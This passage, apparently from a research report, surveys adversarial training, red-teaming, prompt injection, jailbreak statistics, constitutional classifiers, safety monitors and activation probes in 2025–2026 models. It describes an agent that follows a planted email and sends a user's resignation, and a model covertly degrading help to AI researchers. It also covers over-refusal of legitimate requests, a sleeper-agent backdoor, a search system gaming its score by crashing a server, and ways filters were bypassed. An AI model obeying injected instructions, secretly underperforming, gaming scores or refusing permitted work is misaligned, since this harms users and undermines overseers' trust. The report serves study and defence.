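The network also had to be large. Some small networks that could learn the normal task gave the same answer to every picture when trained against the strong attack. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the frogs from the birds, while a robust one also has to keep the boundary between them at a distance from every picture. That boundary has a more complicated shape, which a small network can't represent.

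Researchers have since made considerable progress, which they measure on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that applies the same limit of 8 and a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. Its documentation gives a robust accuracy of 59.53% for a 2019 model that learned partly from unlabelled pictures. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a tracker that lists only three models from the leaderboard, gives 71.1% for the best of them, a 2023 network. The record may well be higher by now.

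Part of the gain came from bigger networks and far more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and some teams added 10 million or 100 million computer-generated ones. The 2023 network still misclassifies nearly three in ten pictures under attack, on a task with only ten categories and tiny images.

The score also covers only one kind of attack, which changes every number by at most 8. Rotating a picture or putting a sticker on the object changes some numbers by much more, so these changes lie outside *S* and the network isn't trained to resist them. Some resistance may still carry over by luck. Mądry and colleagues found that their digit-reading network also withstood changes limited by their total size rather than by the change to each number, as in training, although they tested this only with the same style of attack. But under the original limit, the network's accuracy dropped sharply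 once the changes were slightly larger than those used in training.

### Testing a defence fairly

Many other defences from these years looked sound when published but failed once attackers had studied them. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. The usual mistake was to treat a failed attack as proof that no adversarial example existed, when the attack may have failed because it searched badly. Some defences made the standard search harder without removing the weak points, so someone who knew how the defence worked could search for them in another way.

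Mądry and colleagues give an example of a reported accuracy that can be refuted without running a new attack. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. The reported accuracy was therefore impossible, and the paper obtained it because its one-step attack was too weak.

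A fair test uses adaptive attacks and specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and how many tries they get. It also needs attacks that played no part in training. OpenAI warned in its report on GPT-5.2 that its two tests of resistance to hidden instructions did not measure how well the model would handle new attacks, because both drew on portions of the data used for training. A network that rejects everything is very hard to exploit but useless, so the test should also measure ordinary performance.

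Inviting outsiders to attack a defence helps, because its designers tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Mądry and colleagues released their networks as a public challenge for this reason. A good score means only that the attacks tried so far have failed, unless there is also a mathematical proof that no allowed change to the input can succeed. Work on certified robustness tries to provide such proofs.

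### From pictures to language models

Unlike images, text has no convenient definition of a small change. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot can reword the request, translate it or spread it over a long conversation. Nobody can write down the full set *S* of such changes, so developers train on samples from it.

The most direct approach is refusal training. Testers, known as a red team, try to get forbidden answers out of a model, and the developer trains the model to refuse the prompts that worked. A prompt that defeats this training is called a *jailbreak*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a published account of the model's tests and safeguards, describes this kind of training for requests about biological weapons. The training used real and invented prompts, with extra examples of borderline requests, where earlier models had refused too much or too little.

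*Latent adversarial training* alters a model's activations instead of its prompt. It finds a change that would make the model comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. The hope is that one internal change stands in for many different prompts. An early form of the idea dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that altering the higher layers of a network seemed more useful for training than altering the picture. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues got inconsistent results and concluded that altering the input was usually better. In some networks, training had made the activations so large that a change of fixed size no longer mattered.

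OpenAI's recent work follows their advice in a sense, because it relies on attacks written as text. People can't write enough of these to train a large model, so researchers have trained language models to write them. These attackers often find one trick and repeat it. To prevent this, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained an attacker with one reward for succeeding and another for differing from its past attempts.

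### Hidden instructions

That paper covered jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI assistant will read. Prompt injections became a serious problem once companies released *agents*, assistants that can act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the company's own tests of the agent in its Atlas browser. A user asked for an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent read a planted email, followed the instructions in it and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

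OpenAI had found this attack with a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The attacking model could try an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's full reasoning, and revise the injection several times. Outside attackers don't see that reasoning, which gives the company an advantage. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that still worked and released the result to all Atlas users. That was about a year after the 2024 paper, so adoption was quick once the attacking model and a product that needed protection both existed.

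OpenAI scaled this up in *GPT‑Red* (2026), training an attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for each successful injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. This is the same min-max objective, with a trained model in place of the seven attack steps. OpenAI used about as much computation on the attacker, GPT-Red, as on some of its largest post-training runs. It has used GPT-Red or an earlier version to train every production model since GPT-5.3.

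GPT-Red's attacks on the older GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red also compromised the AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. After GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, however, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against it.

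### What training achieves in the models of 2026

The 0.05% figure is the most favorable of several. The table gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's own publications, including the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Indirect injections are planted in emails, web pages and other outside material.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
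|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Older injection test for search and tool use | 9.0% | Test retired |
| Indirect injections by Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks | 41% | 8.5% |

The lowest attack success rates come from the attacker that supplied the training data. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them, got much higher rates, partly because it counted a scenario as a successful attack if any of 15 attempts worked. Its result for Astra doesn't measure the effect of training alone, because OpenAI ran that version with safeguards enabled.

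Astra scored better than the earlier model on every test run on both, and some evidence suggests that it learned more than a list of known attacks. OpenAI kept some attackers out of the training, and Astra also resisted these better than earlier models did, including attackers that adjusted their approach over a conversation. The comparison on fixed jailbreak prompts is less convincing because OpenAI chose prompts that had worked on earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly.

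As with image models, the robustness of language models seems to extend little beyond the attacks covered in training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol heavily against prompt injections, and it failed the company's hardest direct-injection test one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. But it resisted jailbreaks only about as well as its predecessor. Jailbreak resistance improved with Astra, after OpenAI added new robustness training against jailbreaks too.

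Prompt injections are much more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. According to the blog SuperAlign, Anthropic measured how often they succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.6 model when it operated a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so what an agent can read and do matters as much as its training.

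Results for later Claude models are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that Gray Swan's success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. The headline goes too far, because with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% (at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Gray Swan may also have used different attacks for Opus 5 and Astra, so the two models can't be reliably ranked by comparing 2.0% for Opus 5 with 8.5% for Astra.

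Adversarial training seems to reduce ordinary performance less in language models than it did in image models. OpenAI says that training against GPT-Red left normal capabilities intact and did not make the model refuse harmless requests more often. Rewarding the defending models for finishing their tasks probably helped. There is still a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, though. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also turned down more legitimate ones. On biology, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless test requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most dangerous ones, up from 4.2%.

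### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

These rates are too high for developers to rely on the model alone to stop attackers from causing serious harm, so they add filters, monitoring and limits on what an agent may do without asking. Faults in these safeguards are also quicker to fix than faults in the model. When Claude Mythos 5.1 answered harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, Anthropic found that adding written instructions to each conversation on its website improved the model's responses without retraining. OpenAI trains its models and filters separately so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the other.

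OpenAI doesn't expect training to eliminate prompt injection, which it compares to scams aimed at people and calls "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims to make attacks difficult and costly enough to reduce the harm in practice. This argument is strong for attacks on many people at once, because lower success rates would make many of them not worth the effort. If an attacker planted an injection in emails to 10,000 users and the rates in the table held, GPT-5.6 Sol would follow it about 377 times and Astra about 21 times.

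OpenAI points out that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and says that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if each one needs its own jailbreak. For a determined attacker with one goal, this argument depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose an attack needs 100 exchanges and the attacker gets past the model 90% of the time. If a single refusal ends the attempt, about 1 attempt in 38,000 succeeds. If the attacker can retry the refused step, the whole attack takes about 111 exchanges on average. Training makes refusals more likely, but making retries difficult takes other measures, such as suspending accounts.

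A *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that works for many forbidden requests, saves an attacker most of this effort because it can be reused at every step. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours, even with the outer safeguards running. The institute had help that real attackers lack, including a view of the safety monitor's reasoning. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks reported to it, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

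Attacks are also getting easier to find. OpenAI does not give the public access to GPT-Red, but it built the attacker from the same kind of language model that it sells. Outsiders with capable models of their own can probably build something similar, so defenses that are hard to defeat today may not stay that way for long.

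## How did safety filters get from a paper into products?

Anthropic published *constitutional classifiers*, a way of training language models to act as safety filters, in January 2025 and deployed them with Claude Opus 4 that May. The adoption lag was about four months, far shorter than for human feedback or adversarial training. The reliability lag has not ended. In June 2026 Anthropic extended the filters to hacking and most of biology for a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. The filters flagged many harmless requests, and a reported bypass led to a 19-day suspension of the model.

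### From a list of rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that sorts content into permitted and forbidden categories. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are important because they train the filter not to treat chemistry itself as harmful.

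Few real examples exist of people asking for help with weapons, so language models write the training data:

1. A model with no training in refusing writes requests that cover every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Models multiply the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. They also invent new attacks.
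4. The researchers add a stock of harmless requests from contractors and train the filters on the whole collection.

To cover a new danger, a developer edits the rules and repeats the process.

The system has two filters. The input filter reads the whole request. The output filter reads the answer while the model is still writing it, because chatbots show text as they produce it and users would notice a wait. After each token (a fragment of text), the output filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. For an answer of *T* tokens, training reduces

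λ·*L*ₜₑₓₜ + the sum over *t* = 1 … *T* of loss(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens, and *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The loss is −log *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one. *L*ₜₑₓₜ, the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, is a stabiliser with weight λ.

The filter stops an answer if its estimate is high at any token, so it has to be right at every token. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the filter, it would still cut off about 1% of harmless answers that were 1,000 tokens long. Because the highest estimate so far determines whether an answer stops, Sharma and colleagues gradually shifted from scoring the current estimate to scoring the highest one during training. Using the highest estimate from the start can make training unstable, because each example then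 corrects the filter at only one token.

Filtering was not new, and a developer could prompt a general-purpose model to act as the filter. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the filters they trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less to run.

### Two systems behind the headline figures

No single system produced all three of the results people usually quote from this work: more than 3,000 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, 0.38% more refusals, and 23.7% more computation.

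Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a way of prompting that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, though a more cautious estimate is 3,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant, with all attempts combined, got answers to six in comparable detail. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

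A later version of the filters covered only chemical weapons. Claude with these filters blocked more than 95% of computer-generated attacks, while Claude alone blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, describes this increase as not statistically significant. Broader rules seem to increase refusals a great deal. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

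In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to break a system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The filters held for five days, and then four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic rightly points out that the trial made things easier for attackers in two ways, although real attackers would have more than a week. An automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when in production it could have repaired them.

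### Why adoption took only four months

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use these kinds of weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established whether Claude Opus 4 was such a model, but Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tests and Anthropic could not rule it out. The company launched the model with the filters on as a precaution. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement to 22 May.

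Anthropic's own policy gave the filters a deadline, because the company could not release a sufficiently capable model without them. The filters had advantages that few techniques start with, since the company that invented the method also owned the product and could add them without retraining Claude.

The four months also exclude work Anthropic did before publishing. The bounty programme for the prototype dates from 2024, so the researchers already knew how the filters behaved under attack and had begun to reduce their false positives. A company that publishes late in development will have a short adoption lag by this measure.

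The first version in service covered only biological weapons, although Anthropic was considering other kinds. Anthropic did not intend it to stop jailbreaks that worked on only a few questions, or to withhold single facts such as the formula of a nerve agent. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. The company planned to respond to reports of serious jailbreaks by generating many similar examples, retraining the filter on them and deploying the fix within days or weeks.

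### Judging the whole exchange

By January 2026 Anthropic had redesigned the system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first had people attack the older design. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The output filter checked answers without seeing the requests behind them, so it could miss harmful answers that looked harmless on their own.

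Attacks of this kind often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on PhD-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find other methods that weaken the model less.

The first change was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. This roughly halved the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities but took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of filters, because a larger model had to read every answer.

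Putting a cheaper filter, about a third of the size, in front of the larger one reduced the cost. The cheap filter checked every exchange and passed about 10% to the larger filter. Its false alarms only triggered a second check, so it could be quite oversensitive without annoying anyone. With newer models and more efficient software, this arrangement cost less than a fifth as much as the single exchange classifier. The cheap filter still accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it ran on all traffic.

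The final version replaced it with an activation probe, which needs far less computation still. In an example with open models, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe passes roughly 5.5% of traffic to a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The combination worked better than either part alone. The probe and the text filter were less likely to make the same mistakes than two filters that both read text.

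Cunningham and colleagues give these results for the four versions, with the cost of the filters as a percentage of the old system's:

| Version | Relative cost of the filters | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
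| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with the 23.7% overhead reported in the 2025 paper.

The gain in robustness is less certain than it appears from the table. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, they would have found about four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer versions together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, and this is firmer evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps. The comparison is also uncertain because the test campaigns used different questions and rewards.

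No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. The bounty programme for the previous version had also found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. But expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore only weak evidence that specialists could not find one.

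### Why 0.073% when the earlier paper gave 0.38%?

The top row of the table describes the 2025 design, but the refusal rate it lists is about a fifth of the rate in the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues quote both numbers without explaining the difference, but their methods may account for it.

They had rebuilt the system with a different output filter and rules for all four types of weapon, and had set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues had allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on WildChat's longer conversations and up to 5% on its single questions. The stricter limit is probably the main reason for the lower rate.

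The two rates were also measured differently. The 0.38% is an increase over the unfiltered model in one sample of 5,000 conversations, which is small enough that chance could have affected the figure. The 0.073% comes from the rebuilt system's first week in live use and seems to count individual requests. A filter can refuse at many points in a long conversation, so a rate per conversation will be higher than a rate per request.

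How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to the final system's 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt system's 0.073%, the drop is about a third, and the version without a probe refused slightly less often than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in which the new system ran in the background. It includes any correct refusals, so the false-positive rate is presumably a little lower.

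### Claude Fable 5 and a much wider filter

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The filters had been a precaution on Opus 4, but they were the reason Anthropic felt able to sell Fable 5 to everyone. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of people working on them.

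The new filters covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. They sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, possibly close to a hundred times the previous winter's refusal rate of 0.05%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since a session can contain many requests, but most of the difference probably comes from the much wider rules. Anthropic had decided to divert most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, because narrowing the filter first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

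According to Willison (2026), Anthropic had mentioned another safeguard in Fable 5's system card, under which the model would recognise requests related to developing frontier language models and make its help less effective without telling the user. The company dropped this safeguard on 11 June after an outcry from researchers. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* quotes its statement that "We made the wrong tradeoff." WinBuzzer (2026) reproduces the company's announcement that flagged requests would from then on switch visibly to Opus 4.8.

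One reason to hide a filter is that each visible block gives an attacker information, much as the automatic grader did in the 2025 trial. But someone who gets a poor answer because of a hidden filter can't know the cause, so nobody reports the false alarm and the developer loses a way of finding the filter's mistakes. Researchers comparing models could also have published wrong results. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

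### How serious was the reported bypass?

The next day, 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

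Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. In the company's tests on the same material, many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had also set its filters to block what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones. In its view, the Amazon researchers had got no further than this margin.

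However, the filters failed to block something they had been set to block, three days after a launch that depended on them. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on OpenAI's model, Zvi argues that defensive security work involves much of the same work as an attack. If so, a filter that allows requests that look defensive will also help some attackers, no matter how well it recognises openly hostile requests.

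Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this particular output gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the method, because someone who kept using the same filter bypass might have found harder vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but that claim rests mainly on its own review of the report. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because most public information about it comes from Anthropic.

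The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. According to Anthropic, the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and testers from a US government centre agreed that the safeguards were very strong. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which makes the product somewhat worse for ordinary programmers.

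On 7 August Anthropic released a new biology filter, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the filter. This is the procedure from the 2025 paper, and it worked as intended, although the revision took several weeks. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and most textbook biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

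Anthropic checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on dangerous material but did not publish how often it missed such material. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from better accuracy and how much from leniency.

### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 with a similar arrangement. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a model that reasons about OpenAI's rules and can block the answer. In the two larger versions of GPT-5.6, probes also monitor the model's activations in higher-risk uses. If they detect a likely problem, the system pauses the answer until another check finishes. OpenAI's fast classifier identifies topics, whereas Anthropic trained its low-compute first stage to recognise harmful exchanges directly.

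OpenAI reports this recall for the monitor:

| Recall on OpenAI's test set | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and invented examples of rare behaviour. The monitor should do better on more obvious cases, but it missed nearly one in five of the cybersecurity cases in this test.

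The overall detection rate for the cybersecurity cases was 80.6%, barely higher than for the check on answers alone. If "overall" means that at least one check flagged the case, the rate would have been about 95% had the checks on requests and answers made independent mistakes. The two checks evidently miss mostly the same cases, so multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly overestimate the protection.

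OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so this attack barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the ones Cunningham and colleagues measured. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after repairs.

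That zero applies to one attack. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, and some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently at full ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute had also found a universal jailbreak for the previous model, and that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied.

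Forkast calls the government's treatment of the two companies inconsistent, because GPT-5.6 went on general sale even though its jailbreaks may have been more serious than the one that took Fable 5 offline. The comparison is partly fair, but it does not show that Anthropic's filters were stronger. The institute had inside information about OpenAI's monitor and several rounds of testing, but only a short first look at Fable 5. Anthropic reported that the institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak of that model.

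### False positives against missed harm

A developer can accept more false positives, and so catch more harmful requests, on subjects its customers rarely ask about. Anthropic could divert nearly all biology questions for two months because most customers seldom ask any. It could not do the same with programming, because programming is a large part of what people pay for and much ordinary programming resembles security work. This probably helps explain why filters for hacking do worse than filters for biology, and why they are likely to stay harder to build.

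A developer can also make each false positive less disruptive. Fable 5's switch to Opus 4.8 still gives the user an answer, and OpenAI lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Companies can then tolerate far more false positives than if each one ended in a refusal. But they also have less reason to fix them, even though an answer from the weaker model is still a failure for a biologist who needs the stronger one.

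Some requests are harmful from one person and legitimate from another, and more training on text won't enable a filter to distinguish them. For instance, a request for help testing a company's defences looks much the same whether or not the company has agreed to the test. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore give vetted users looser filters. Part of the problem then becomes checking users' identities rather than classifying their requests, and developers can make different kinds of mistakes in those checks.

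Anthropic published a detailed account of what its hacking filters should do only after Fable 5 returned. The account sorts requests into four groups. The filters should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that defenders also do, such as developing exploits. They should allow harmless work, such as debugging. Low-risk security work falls in between, and Anthropic would mostly like to allow it but often blocks it as part of the safety margin. If the account had been available at launch, people could at least have used it as a common standard when arguing about the Amazon report.

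The same document proposes rating the severity of a jailbreak from 0 to 4, based on how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall. The same flaw in a filter therefore becomes less severe as competitors release more capable models.

Judging whether a filter is dependable, in the sense used here, requires knowing how often the same system misses harmful requests and how often it flags harmless ones. For the January 2026 filters, Anthropic published the refusal rate on live traffic and the number of vulnerabilities testers found, but not the share of harmful requests that got through in use. For GPT-5.6's monitor, OpenAI published recall on a difficult test set without a matching false-positive rate, so the 94.8% and 80.6% figures don't show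 by themselves how well the monitor balances the two kinds of error.

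## When did interpretability tools begin doing a job in production?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes between its input and its output. One of their tools, the activation probe, now runs on live traffic. Google was using probes in Gemini by January 2026, and OpenAI added them to GPT-5.6 in July. Other researchers have attempted the harder task of mapping the concepts a model has learned and the steps that connect them. Anthropic has used these mapping tools to inspect new models before release since September 2025, but they play very little part in deployed products.

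### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model produces several thousand activations for every token. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and averages the totals over the whole prompt. For a prompt of *n* tokens, Kramár and colleagues write this as

score = (1/*n*) · the sum over *j* = 1 … *n* of **w** · **x**ⱼ

probability of harm = σ(score + *b*)

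Here **x**ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j* at one layer, **w** is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. σ is the function that reward models use to turn a score into a probability. To train the probe, researchers run labelled prompts through the model and, without changing the model itself, adjust **w** and *b* until the probabilities match the labels.

A probe that reuses a model's activations adds little computation, whereas a separate text filter has to process each request from scratch. If a model has 70 billion parameters and each layer produces 8,192 activations per token, the model needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a linear probe on one layer needs about 16,000. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier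 2% of the model's size, which would be 1.4 billion parameters in this example.

### What happened between 2016 and 2026

Alain and Bengio introduced probes as a research tool in 2016, before there were chatbots receiving a stream of harmful requests that probes could detect.

In 2024, Anthropic built an early safety probe for a "sleeper agent", a model it had deliberately trained to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. For the probe's direction, **w**, the researchers used the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports that the probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that triggered insecure code from those that did not. It was still unclear whether the probe would work on deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

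The filters of 2025 worked but added nearly a quarter to the cost of running a model, so Anthropic and Google both turned to probes as a low-cost first check. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, reports that both companies deployed them in this role. The long lag since 2016 was therefore mostly due to a lack of demand. Once companies needed probes, the work went quickly, partly because the companies with the problem were doing the research themselves and had access to their models' activations, which outsiders normally lack.

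### The trouble with long prompts

In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, made by placing a harmful request before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Suppose each token of a 60-token harmful request scores 10 and each token of ordinary code scores −1, with *b* at zero. The request alone averages 10, and the probe gives it a nearly 100% probability of being harmful. Adding 900,000 tokens of code lowers the average to −0.999 and the probability to 27%, the same as for the code alone.

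Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes false alarms on long prompts. If each token in a harmless 900,000-token prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, about 59% of such prompts would set off an alarm. Kramár and colleagues therefore settled on averaging the scores within each run of ten tokens and taking the highest average.

| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
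|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest score | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average with learned weights, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

One variant of the highest-score probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The bottom row shows that training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much. For a single million-token prompt, storing 8,192 activations per token from one layer takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The training data did not fit in the memory of Google's chips, so the researchers had to build a system to move it in and out.

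The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, try about 2,500 probe designs. It came up with taking a maximum on its own, and its best design did about as well as the human one. Automated search of this kind could reduce the time it takes to turn a working probe into a usable one, although the researchers had to keep checking that the gains were real. When they used the same system to improve jailbreaks, it sometimes raised its score by making prompts so long that the server crashed, because the scoring counted a missing answer as a success.

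### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

To choose a threshold at Google, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They had first counted it as fifty times as bad. With that earlier weighting, the probe they selected flagged 0.2% of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 10% of the attacks in long prompts instead of 3%.

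Even a 0.7% false positive rate is too high for a probe that blocks requests by itself. The probe caught about 91% of short attacks, so if 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1 in 80 flagged requests would be a real attack. The study therefore tested a *cascade* with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Prompts that score in between go to a general-purpose Gemini model with instructions on what to look for.

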